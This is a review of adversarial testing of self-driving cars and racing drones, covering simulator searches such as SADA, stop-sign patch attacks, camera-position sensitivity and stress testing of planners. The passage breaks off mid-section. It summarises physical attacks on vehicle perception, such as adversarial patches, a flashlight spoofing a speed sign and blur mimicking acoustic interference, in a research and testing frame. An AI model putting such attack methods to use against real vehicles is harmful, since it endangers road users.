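# Adversarial robustness of self-driving cars and racing drones: how failures are found and what they show

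## How driving and racing systems work and what an adversary can change

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working under conditions that a person or search program has chosen because they make it perform badly. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Transfuser, a neural network that drives a car, on a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA driving simulator, where it earned the top score of 100. When they blurred every camera frame to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser, the score fell to 0.13.

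That score multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian halves the factor, and running a stop sign cuts it by a fifth. Transfuser still covered 65% of the route, so almost all of the loss came from infractions. It must have committed at least nine, even if each carried the heaviest penalty. But this was a single route, and other attacks gave erratic results on it. A second network, Interfuser, scored 74 with clean images because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 under several settings of simulated electromagnetic interference. The score of 0.13 is therefore a fair indication of how far a competent system can fall, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen on a road.

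### From a camera frame to the wheels

The traditional design for a self-driving car is modular, with separate programs that each do one job and pass the result on. An object detector marks the objects in each camera frame and gives each one a class (car, pedestrian, stop sign) and a confidence. A tracker links detections across frames, so that a pedestrian who appears in several frames becomes a single object with a position and a speed. A prediction module estimates where each road user will go over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path and a speed for the ego vehicle (the one the system controls), and a controller converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake.

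When the car moves, its camera records a slightly different scene, which the system then processes to choose its next action. A closed-loop test preserves this feedback loop, so the system's actions change what its sensors pick up next. An open-loop test uses recorded frames, which the system's actions cannot affect. The difference matters a great deal for robustness because, in a closed loop, a small steering error can either grow from frame to frame or disappear.

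An end-to-end policy replaces most of the chain with one trained network that maps sensor input to a path or to control commands. Engineers train it to imitate recorded driving or use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Some of these policies skip detection and prediction, while others learn detection or depth estimation as side tasks, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reports that end-to-end policies have fewer components but are hard to interpret. When a modular car runs a stop sign, an engineer can check whether the detector reported the sign, but an end-to-end policy may have no such output to check.

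*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks at several points in the driving system of model cars. The cars take 30 frames a second, keep the bottom half of each, shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels and pass it to a network that outputs one point on the road to aim for. A simple controller turns the point's horizontal position into a steering angle. Overwriting the network's output shifted the steering by 0.72 on the car's own scale, and false lane lines from a projector shifted it by 0.27. Delaying or dropping frames shifted it by less than 0.1, even though the frame rate fell by about three quarters. All of these attacks except the projector assume that the attacker has already broken into the car's software. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that most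 of the system-level attacks studied instead alter the environment and target perception, and that few target planning, localisation or control directly.

### A drone that locates itself from gates

Racing drones fly a known course through a series of gates. The Abu Dhabi championship allows them one forward-facing camera and a cheap inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) explains that the drones are limited to one camera because human pilots also fly from a single camera feed. Position estimates from the inertial sensor alone drift, because they are calculated by adding up accelerations and the small errors accumulate. The drone corrects this drift using camera views of the gates, whose sizes and positions are known.

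*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won the April 2025 race, beat three human world champions and reached about 100 km/h. The drone takes 90 images a second and crops each around where the nearest gates should appear. One neural network picks out the pixels that belong to a gate. The software then uses geometry to find the gate's corners and to calculate the drone's position relative to the gate from where those corners lie in the image. A Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a forecast with noisy measurements, merges this position estimate with the inertial readings. A second, very small network (three layers of 64 neurons) turns the merged estimate into motor commands 500 times a second.

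The team acknowledges three weaknesses. The control network treats every position estimate as exact, the corner finder depends on rectangular gates, and nothing on board detects other drones, so in a four-drone race theirs flew into a competitor. Much of a car's software deals with other road users, but this drone has no equivalent, so the obvious targets for an adversary are its view of the gates and its inertial sensor.

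### Adversarial examples, narrow and wide

The narrow sense of "adversarial" comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the adversary's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here x is an image, y the correct answer for it and θ the model's internal parameters. The loss L is larger when the model's answer is worse. The adversary searches a set S of permitted changes for the change δ that makes the loss largest. S usually limits the change in each pixel to a small amount ε, so that a person would still give the same answer for the altered image. If the model gets the altered image wrong, that image is called an adversarial example.

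Anyone with access to the model can search for δ by computing the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The quickest method moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step: x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside S after each one. Neither method is guaranteed to find the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and kept reaching similar losses. This is encouraging, but the images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the exact worst case usually takes too much computation to find. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that a better one would also fail.

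On a moving vehicle, the time needed to compute an attack also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a ten-step search on board their model cars, the processing time per frame rose by 3,360% and the frame rate fell by 68.5%, so the attack slowed the computer as well as fooling the network. *UniAda* (2026) avoids searching on every frame by computing a single change intended to disturb both steering and speed across a sequence of images.

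An attacker at the roadside doesn't control pixels. Carlini and colleagues call the small-change threat model highly limited, but they think a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. The formula still applies outdoors if S changes. For a printed patch, such as stickers on a stop sign, S permits any change inside a small region and none outside it. Attackers can also use light. *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026) cites a survey by Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone that includes an attack using a flashlight to make a speed limit of 30 km/h pass for 80.

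With a simulator, the search can cover semantic parameters, which are scene settings with a plain meaning, such as camera height, light direction or track shape. The SADA study did this for object detectors, cars and racing drones. δ then becomes a list of settings, and L measures how badly the whole run went. The list can include the behaviour of others, such as when a neighbouring car cuts in, and the scene need not look odd.

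### What the adversary knows

In a white-box attack, the adversary has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. In a black-box attack, the adversary has none of this knowledge but may be able to send the model inputs and observe its outputs. This is difficult against a moving car because the many queries take too long, as *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. The adversary can instead build the attack on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hope that it transfers to the target.

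An attack built on one model often works less well on another. An image classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transferred ones. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) obtained a stop-sign pattern from its inventors and tried it on their own copy of the same type of detector. The pattern hid the sign about 47% of the time at 40 to 45 metres and never at any shorter distance. They suspect that their copy had different trained parameters.

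An attacker can know a model without knowing the rest of the vehicle, for example by understanding a detector thoroughly but knowing nothing about the tracker that uses its output. Nearly every attack that *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* reviews was carried out without prior knowledge of the system.

### Attackers and testers

"Adversarial" also covers both attacks, such as making a car run a stop sign, and tests in which an engineer uses a search program to find failures so that the manufacturer can fix them. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a self-driving car. Researchers may want to know how it copes with worst-case situations even if they don't believe anyone would try to make it crash. Carlini and colleagues suspect that real attackers have little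 financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

If a system fails in one random situation in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. The results would almost certainly look the same as those for a system that never fails. A tester who searches for situations likely to cause a failure may find one much sooner, but this doesn't show how often that failure would occur in random situations.

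Attacking a system and testing it also require different evidence. An attacker has to build the attack, put it in place and avoid being noticed, usually without access to the model. A tester has the model and can change the weather at will, but has to show that the resulting scene could occur. An intricate printed pattern is unlikely to appear on a road by chance, so it matters mainly if someone would bother to print it, whereas low sun behind a white lorry can occur without an attacker.

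### Why a missed detection may change nothing

When a detector misses a stop sign in one frame, that is a component-level failure, and it becomes a system-level failure only if the car runs the sign. Wang and colleagues found that earlier papers on hiding objects from detectors had measured only the component, usually as an attack success rate per frame, so they tested whether the attacks also caused system-level failures. They filmed printed attack signs along a car's line of approach and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then fed those miss rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, with ten trials each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The most effective attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time on average, but none of the attacks ever made the car run it.

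The tracker explains this, because it opens a track after H detections in a row and deletes it only after R misses in a row. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, H is 4 and R is 6. The simulation drew each frame's result independently, so with a miss rate p, the chance that a given six frames are all misses is p⁶, which is under 2% when p is 0.5 and about 53% when p is 0.9. The location of the misses also matters, because the attacks worked best at long range and the detector was finding the sign again by the time the car had to brake. At 30 mph the braking distance was about 15 metres, and one attack hid the sign in fewer than 10% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At that rate, the chance that a given six frames are all misses is less than one in a million. *SoK* (2022) had already reported the same pattern: two of three attacks never caused a violation, the third did so only at 10 mph,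 and tracking was the main reason.

The zero violation rate depended on hard braking, about 6 m/s². With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², one of the same attacks at 35 mph made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. The simulation also treated frames as independent, but neighbouring real frames look alike, so misses probably cluster and long streaks of misses should be more common than the simulation allowed. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which the tracker can still lose the sign before the car must brake, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

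A policy without a separate tracker may be less able to tolerate brief image corruption. Transfuser's score fell to 36 when Sahu and colleagues blurred only every eleventh frame, roughly twice a second. This is only loosely comparable to a patch attack, since blur degrades the whole view and a patch affects one sign. The racing drone's Kalman filter helps it tolerate corrupted images. Bahnam and colleagues report that the drone completed the course with half its images corrupted by an electrical fault. On a flight with 75% corrupted, it covered more than 25 metres without a valid image, cleared one gate and hit the next.

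Drone racing has the opposite reporting problem. Its evaluations often record whether the mission succeeded but omit standard measures of detection, position estimation and control, according to *Robust Tightly-Coupled Filter-Based Monocular Visual-Inertial State Estimation and Graph-Based Evaluation* (2026).

### Who is driving, and where

Whether a car's mistake ends in a crash also depends on whether a person is watching. The usual scale of driving automation, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering society SAE, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Under the definitions in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 2 system can steer and brake at the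 same time, but it counts as driver assistance because the driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, with a driver ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such driver within its limits, and a Level 5 system has no limits. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the scale from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

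The automation level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only briefly, so an experiment that defeats it hasn't tested the Level 2 system.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker intends it. Until recently, the Level 3 systems on sale in Germany worked only on approved motorways, in good weather and at up to 60 km/h, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is active, so it has a strong reason to keep the domain narrow.

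For a tester, the domain determines which failures count. If a search finds that such a system cannot follow its lane in heavy snow, the result does not contradict what the maker promised, as long as the system refuses to engage there or hands back control in time. An attacker is not limited by the domain and can also attack inside it, for example by putting a patch beside an approved motorway on a clear day.

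## Searching a simulator for scenes that make a system fail

In a simulator, a tester can raise a car's camera by 20 cm, repeat the same drive and see whether the car still arrives. When several settings vary together, there are too many combinations to try, so some researchers let a program choose which ones to test. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020), which first appeared in 2018, used such a program to test an object detector, a driving policy and a racing drone. All three systems are now old, and their scores are mostly of historical interest.

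The method behind SADA (semantic adversarial diagnostic attacks) has held up better, because Hamdi and colleagues wanted the program to learn the full range of settings under which a system fails, rather than just list failures. An engineer could then see what the failures have in common.

### From settings to a score

The settings form a list of numbers, μ, each with a minimum and a maximum. The simulator builds an environment E(μ) from them. At every time step t, the system under test, A, acts on an observation, and the simulator updates the scene and awards a reward r. Adding up the rewards gives the episode score:

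$$Q(A, E_\mu) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

A run counts as a failure if Q is at or below a threshold ε, which the tester picks for each task. For an object detector, a run is a single time step, and the score is the detector's confidence in the correct class.

Hamdi and colleagues call the settings with Q ≤ ε the fooling distribution. Their definition specifies which settings belong to it but not how much weight each one gets. Since they sample settings uniformly, every failing setting presumably counts equally, whether or not it would occur on a real road.

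The adversary treats both the system and the simulator as black boxes: it proposes a μ and learns only the score.

### Training a generator on the worst runs

The program first draws N settings at random, runs the system under each, and keeps the 100 runs with the lowest scores. N was 20,000 for each class of object in the detection task, but only 1,000 each for driving and racing. A single driving episode took 15 minutes, so running 1,000 in sequence would take more than ten days.

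The 100 survivors become the training data for a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a list of settings. The discriminator D looks at a list of settings and estimates the probability that it came from the survivors and not from the generator. If S is the set of survivors, the training problem is

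$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim S}[\log D(\mu)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by telling the two sources apart, and the generator lowers it by producing settings that the discriminator misclassifies as survivors. Both networks are small, with two layers each. Once trained, the generator can produce new settings without further simulation. Hamdi and colleagues call this method a black-box GAN.

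Hamdi and colleagues then add a step called boosting. The program runs the system on a batch of the generator's proposals and adds them to the pool with their scores. It then picks the worst 100 from the enlarged pool and trains a fresh generator on those. To save computing time, they scored fewer proposals than the method calls for and entered each one in the pool five times. The training set of 100 could therefore contain as few as 20 different settings.

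To grade the finished generator, they draw new settings from it and run the system on each one. The attack fooling rate (AFR) is the share of these settings with Q ≤ ε. It measures how well the generator finds settings that make the system fail, not how often the system would fail in use.

### A detector, a driving policy and a drone

The detector was YOLOv3, a fast network that works on single images. Hamdi and colleagues placed one object in the middle of an urban scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and varied eight numbers: the camera's distance, two angles for the camera, two for the light and three for the object's colour. The objects came from 100 3D models in 12 classes, including trucks, bicycles and dining tables. YOLOv3 was counted as failing if its confidence in the correct class was 0.3 or less. The boosted generator reached an average AFR of 80.5%, compared with 45.7% for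 random settings.

Even with no adversary, YOLOv3 missed 45.7% of the objects and 73.8% of the trucks. The objects were semi-metallic, had random colours and could face the camera at odd angles, so the scenes probably looked little like the photographs YOLOv3 was trained on. Some of the failures the search found may reflect a weakness on this kind of rendering. The results also varied a lot by class. The boosted generator scored 100% on buses, chairs and trucks but only 33% on aeroplanes.

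The driving policy was an end-to-end network trained by imitation. It drove in CARLA using a camera image and a command such as "turn right at the next intersection". The search could change the camera's height, its pitch (how far it tilts up or down) and the weather, but not the behaviour of other road users, which is the subject of separate work. The car attempted five routes for each combination, and its score was the share it completed. With ε at 0.6, a setting counted as a failure if the car completed three or fewer of the five routes.

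The boosted generator scored 100% on all three driving tasks: going straight, taking one turn, and navigating between two random points. Random settings scored 8%, 18% and 48%. The GAN wasn't needed to search only three settings, because a simpler method also scored 100% on every task. That method used Gaussian process regression to predict the score for any combination of settings from earlier runs, then chose the combinations with the lowest predictions.

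Drone racing was harder. In the simulator Sim4CV, each track was a smooth curve through three to five anchor points, with gates at even intervals, and the search changed the track by moving the points. The drone used a neural network to pick waypoints from its camera image and a conventional controller to fly to them. If it took more than ten seconds to reach a gate, the simulator put it back at the previous one. The drone's score was the percentage of gates it passed, and a score of 70% or less counted as a failure.

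On five-anchor tracks, the boosted generator's AFR was 92%, compared with 16% for random tracks and 44% for Gaussian process regression. The search covered ten coordinates, and this was the GAN's clearest advantage in AFR.

### What the failures had in common

YOLOv3 mostly failed when the camera looked down on an object from the front or from behind. Strong reflections off the surface made detection worse. Colour had little effect, although the generator tended to choose colours close to the background. A car's camera rarely looks down on a truck, so the finding about camera angle matters more for drones and traffic cameras than for cars.

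Weather was the least important setting for the driving policy, while small changes in the camera's height and pitch were enough to make it fail. Hamdi and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the policy's training, which included several kinds of weather but only one camera position. The racing drone failed on sharp turns. With three anchor points, the generator could hardly produce a sharp turn, so it crowded the gates together instead, which made the drone more likely to hit one.

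These diagnoses are sensible, but they may not apply beyond the simulated objects. Hamdi and colleagues tested this by learning bad viewpoints on one 3D model and trying them on another. Viewpoints learned on a detailed car worked 88.8% of the time on that car and 90.4% of the time on a simple one. Viewpoints learned on the simple car fooled YOLOv3 96.4% of the time on that car but 0.0% of the time on the detailed one, compared with 26.0% for random viewpoints. Motorbikes showed a similar drop, from 92.0% on a simple model to 0.8% and 3.2% on two detailed ones. Since the simple car's viewpoints did worse than random ones on the detailed car, the generator had not found a general weakness.

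Failures caused by blocking the view transferred better, at least for motorbikes. When the search could move a pole that covered 15% of the image, settings learned on the simple motorbike still caused failures more than 90% of the time on both detailed motorbikes. For cars, the rate fell from 96.8% to 36.0%, barely above the 32.4% for random settings.

Hamdi and colleagues also ran a small test outside the simulator. They photographed a toy motorbike with a phone under an office spotlight, using some viewpoints from the generator and some chosen at random. YOLOv3 failed on 21% of the photographs from the generator's viewpoints and on 4.3% of the random ones. The angles found in simulation were therefore also harder with a real camera, although YOLOv3 still recognised the toy in about four out of five photographs taken from them.

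### How much of the fooling distribution the generator learned

*SADA* mainly claims that its generator learns the whole fooling distribution, which can be tested using the "full set" failure rate the paper reports for each task. If this rate is the share of the randomly sampled settings at or below ε, then 106 of the 1,000 settings for straight driving were failures, and keeping the worst 100 covers about 94% of them. In navigation, 463 of the 1,000 failed, so keeping the worst 100 covers only about 22%.

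| Task | Failing settings in the sample | Share kept | AFR, random | AFR, boosted | Spread, Gaussian fit | Spread, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (average class) | 7,420 of 20,000 | 1.3% | 45.7% | 80.5% | 0.548 | 0.100 |
| Driving straight | 106 of 1,000 | 94% | 8% | 100% | 0.087 | 0.014 |
| One turn | 195 of 1,000 | 51% | 18% | 100% | 0.528 | 0.001 |
| Navigation | 463 of 1,000 | 22% | 48% | 100% | 0.439 | 0.058 |
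| Racing, 3 anchors | 170 of 1,000 | 59% | 22% | 86% | 0.573 | 0.084 |
| Racing, 4 anchors | 235 of 1,000 | 43% | 30% | 98% | 0.448 | 0.030 |
| Racing, 5 anchors | 158 of 1,000 | 63% | 16% | 92% | 0.568 | 0.003 |

In the detection row, the full-set rate is about four-fifths of the rate for random settings in nearly every class. The two should agree, so one of them may use a different denominator. With either rate, the filter keeps little more than 1% of the failing settings.

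The filter keeps the worst runs, so it probably leaves out settings under which the car completed two or three routes out of five. A hundred settings drawn at random from the 463 would fairly represent how the car fails at navigation, even though the share is low. For the detector, the 100 worst of several thousand are presumably all outright misses.

The last two columns of the table show a larger problem, the lack of variety in the GAN's proposals. Hamdi and colleagues scaled every setting to run from −1 to 1 and measured the spread of each method's proposals as the average standard deviation per setting. Settings spread evenly over the whole range would give 0.577. One of the baselines was a single Gaussian, a multi-dimensional bell curve, fitted to the worst 100 settings, so its spread should be close to theirs. For five-anchor tracks it was 0.568, so the worst tracks were scattered over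 nearly the whole range. The GAN trained on those tracks had a spread of only 0.202, which fell to 0.003 after boosting.

This is mode collapse, a well-known fault of GANs in which the generator keeps repeating a few outputs. Hamdi and colleagues checked for it partly by confirming that the spread was not zero, but a spread of 0.003 means that the generator was producing nearly the same track every time. The AFR of 92% is then close to the drone's failure rate over many flights on one bad track. The remark that the generator "consistently" produces sharp turns is also much less meaningful.

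The training objective allows this repetition. Its strict form requires the generator's settings to match the fooling distribution exactly, but Hamdi and colleagues relax it so that the settings only have to lie inside that distribution. A generator that produces the same failing setting every time fully meets the relaxed condition. AFR doesn't penalise repetition either. On four-anchor tracks, Gaussian process regression had an AFR of 94% with a spread of 0.492, while the boosted GAN had an AFR of 98% with a spread of 0.030. An engineer who wants to know how the drone fails would learn more from the varied tracks that Gaussian process regression produced.

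In the paper's supplement, Hamdi and colleagues give a convergence argument. They start from a theorem that exhaustive random search reaches every setting that minimises a given function as the number of samples goes to infinity. They choose the function max(0, Q − ε), which is zero for every failing setting, so an endless search would find every failing setting. They then cite the original result on GANs that the generator recovers the distribution of its training data.

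In the experiments, though, the training set stays at 100 samples however many the program draws. Raising N without enlarging the training set would make those 100 samples more extreme without making them more representative. The result on GANs also assumes networks with enough capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at each step, and the measured spreads suggest that training fell well short of that ideal.

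By a similar argument, boosting can't raise the system's average score from one round to the next if each new generator matches the average score of the settings it trained on. AFR is a different quantity, but it should move with the average score. After boosting, AFR fell in five of the 12 object classes, including cars, where it went from 81.6% to 67.4%.

The failures among the random runs, 463 of them in the navigation task, were already a fair sample of the fooling distribution before any GAN was used. A generator is most useful for finding rare failures that random tests miss, but in these experiments random settings failed at least 8% of the time. If only one setting in a million failed, collecting 100 failures for a training set would take about 100 million runs, or more than 2,800 years of simulation at 15 minutes per run. A search for rare failures has to work towards them from near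 misses, and *SADA* doesn't test whether its generator could do that.

### Newer detectors with the camera moved

Carmakers face SADA's camera problem whenever they put the same software into a different car model. Two of the more careful recent studies of this problem come from Mercedes-Benz and Porsche. Both apply fixed changes instead of running an adversarial search, so a search over the same settings could only find equal or larger losses.

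In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) recorded the same CARLA traffic from two sets of six cameras, one positioned as on an SUV and the other 50 cm lower and closer together, as on a subcompact. They trained six detectors designed between about 2021 and 2023 on one set and tested them on the other. These detectors locate objects in three dimensions, a harder task than YOLOv3's. The researchers scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false alarms.

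The move lowered scores by 19.6 points on average, but the drop varied widely between detectors. StreamPETR scored 52.7 on the subcompact when it had trained there and 17.3 when it had trained on the SUV. BEVFormer's score fell only from 61.1 to 50.8 in the same comparison. Embacher and colleagues attribute the difference to how each detector relates images to positions in space. BEVFormer keeps a fixed grid of positions around the car and uses the known camera geometry to look up where each position appears in the images. StreamPETR adjusts its estimates of where objects are, and it seems to learn adjustments that suit only one camera mounting.

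Embacher and colleagues partly reversed the loss by rebuilding each SUV recording as a 3D scene, rendering it from the subcompact's camera positions and retraining the detectors on the result. The average loss on the subcompact shrank from 18.5 points to 7.8. Most of the improvement was in the detectors that had lost the most, except for BEVDet, which lost 12.5 points in the switch from the SUV to the subcompact and recovered 0.1.

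*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 14 camera arrangements, on vehicles from a sports car to a fire engine, using identical scenes for each. Three of the four detectors failed almost completely when the cameras' field of view differed from the one in training. But the detectors were already weak. The best averaged only about 16 points out of 100 even with the cameras it was trained on, and training used at most 80 short scenes, so a production system might be less affected.

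Training on a mixture of six arrangements helped on average, but the detector still lost between 38% and 71% of its score on three new ones. Bader and colleagues' conclusion that camera position matters more than field of view is doubtful. They base it on position having the largest weight in their formula for the difference between two arrangements, but the weights multiply distances and angles, which have different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Also, for two of the three detectors that the formula fits well, dropping field of view makes its predictions far worse than dropping position does.

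Training on much more varied data doesn't remove blind spots either. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that accept any object name as a text prompt and were trained on vast image collections. They used an image generator to paint unusual objects into real street photographs. The detectors missed some of these objects, and whether they missed one depended more on its position in the picture than on what it was.

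### End-to-end policies: camera, heading and weather

The end-to-end policy in SADA failed when its camera moved slightly, and some policies from the past few years do too. *VR-Drive* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that re-renders recorded drives from cameras that are tilted, higher, lower or further forward. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare several planners by how far their planned paths strayed from the human driver's. With the original cameras, World4Drive had the smallest error of the camera-based planners, 0.48 m. Its error rose to 5.01 m with cameras 0.7 m lower and to 7.10 m with cameras 1 m further forward.

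Hashimoto and colleagues found the cause in their own modified version of World4Drive, which had an error of 6.61 m when the cameras were moved forward. The network receives the images together with numbers that describe where each camera sits. When they kept the shifted images but gave the network the old, now incorrect, camera positions, the error dropped to 0.51 m. The new view had therefore done almost no harm, and the error came from the position values, because the network had trained with only one set and didn't work with any others.

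This suggests that the weakness can be fixed, as do the results for VR-Drive, a planner by Cho and colleagues that trains on images rendered from many camera positions. Its error stayed between 0.60 and 0.72 m under every change. But the test is open-loop, and a small path error is weak evidence of good driving, because the lowest error, 0.29 m in every condition, came from a planner that uses no images and extrapolates from the car's own motion.

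Models do much worse in closed-loop tests. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading end-to-end models on 269 ordinary turns, using three simulators that build photorealistic scenes from recordings of real drives. The models completed 36% of the turns on average, and the best result for any model in any simulator was 68%. Replays of the human drivers passed 88 to 100%. Four of the same models had produced acceptable plans for 86 to 95% of the turns in NAVSIM, a popular open-loop benchmark.

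A small rotation of the car could make these turns fail. Gao and colleagues tested three models, one of which they had trained themselves, on turns that each model normally completed. When they rotated the car by 4° at the entry to the junction, the models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. The direction that caused failures differed between models, and rotating the car the other way caused none. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs.

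They also made about half of the failed turns succeed by correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°. Corrections of the same size in random directions fixed almost none. Rotating the car changes its direction of travel as well as its camera's view, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of viewpoint, but it does show that models eight years newer than SADA's are sensitive to small angles.

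A failure found in a single simulator may be partly due to that simulator. In the same experiments, five of the seven models, counting the one by Gao and colleagues, had a "home" simulator where their developers had trained them or reported results. These five passed 64% of the turns in their home simulators and 36% in the other two. Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66% in one simulator and 28% in another.

SADA's diagnosis has held up worst on weather. Its policy had trained in several kinds of weather and coped with them, but some current models have trouble in severe conditions. In *Safe2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated safety scenarios, the camera-only model SimLingo hit parts of the road layout in 16 of 33 stormy-night scenarios. LEAD, which also has lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and radar, did so in 7. The extra sensors are the obvious explanation, though the models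 differ in other ways too. Both models got stuck in 9 of the 33 scenarios.

Tests with real bad weather are scarcer. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on driving scenes recorded in fog, rain, snow and low light. These models answer questions about images, and some developers now use them for driving. Their performance fell consistently, and extra training on bad-weather scenes recovered some of the loss.

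*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a way to connect simulated disturbances with real ones. It reports more than 740 test runs, totalling over 48 hours of driving, which progress from the driving model alone to the model on its actual hardware and then to a real vehicle. The real disturbances include mud on the windscreen, raindrops and glare. Each of these had only three runs per model on the full route, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one.

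### Tracks that a drone has never seen

Racing drones still handle unfamiliar track shapes badly, even when no adversary chooses the tracks. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) generated test tracks much as SADA did, by placing gates at even intervals along a smooth curve. Policies trained on a single track, the usual approach in racing, completed 0.0% of the new tracks. An earlier policy designed to generalise completed 2.4%.

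To find out why, Green and colleagues took a policy that had mastered a figure-of-eight and added one gate on the path it already flew. The drone didn't need to change course, yet it cleared the extra gate, lost stability and crashed. Another policy turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track, in the direction its training track had required. Such policies seem to memorise one flight, including the exact sequence of views or positions along it. SADA's drone was a different kind of system. It failed only 16% of random five-anchor tracks, although the pass mark was generous and the drone went back to the last gate when it got stuck.

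Memorising a track is acceptable in a race on a known course, but it takes time. Competition teams spend days to weeks preparing for each configuration, according to *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026). Learning to handle one kind of surprise also doesn't prepare a policy for every other kind. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a policy that could dodge randomly placed obstacles still failed on new track layouts.

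Green and colleagues got much better results by training one policy on many tracks and replacing each track when the policy stopped improving on it. Their policy completed 69.8% of unseen simulated tracks when it received exact positions and speeds, and 60.8% when it had to find the gates in camera images. In simulation it was 14.5% slower than policies trained for each track. The version with exact positions also completed all four tracks they built for real flights. Even so, it failed on about three in ten of the unseen simulated tracks, though nobody had chosen them to be difficult.

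## Simulated traffic that defeats a planner

SADA's search could change a car's camera and the weather, but not what other drivers did. Other drivers can defeat a planner even when its perception is perfect, because the planner still has to guess where their cars will be a few seconds later. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, tested a simple rule-based planner in simulation, giving it the exact position and speed of every nearby car. It crashed in 1.2% of the recorded traffic scenes, and in 27.4% of the same scenes after a search program changed how the other cars moved.

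A crash like this is useful to an engineer only if real traffic could have moved that way and a good driver could have avoided the collision. Both conditions are hard to check, and they cause most of the disagreement about these searches.

### The most likely way to crash

Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, originally for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. It uses probability to keep the search realistic. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the general form. At each time step t the simulator is in a state s, and the search picks a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading or another driver's swerve. A probability model p gives the likelihood of each disturbance. If E is the set of failure states, the search solves

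$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

The probabilities are needed because an unconstrained adversary can almost always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment.

A reinforcement learning program does the searching, with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

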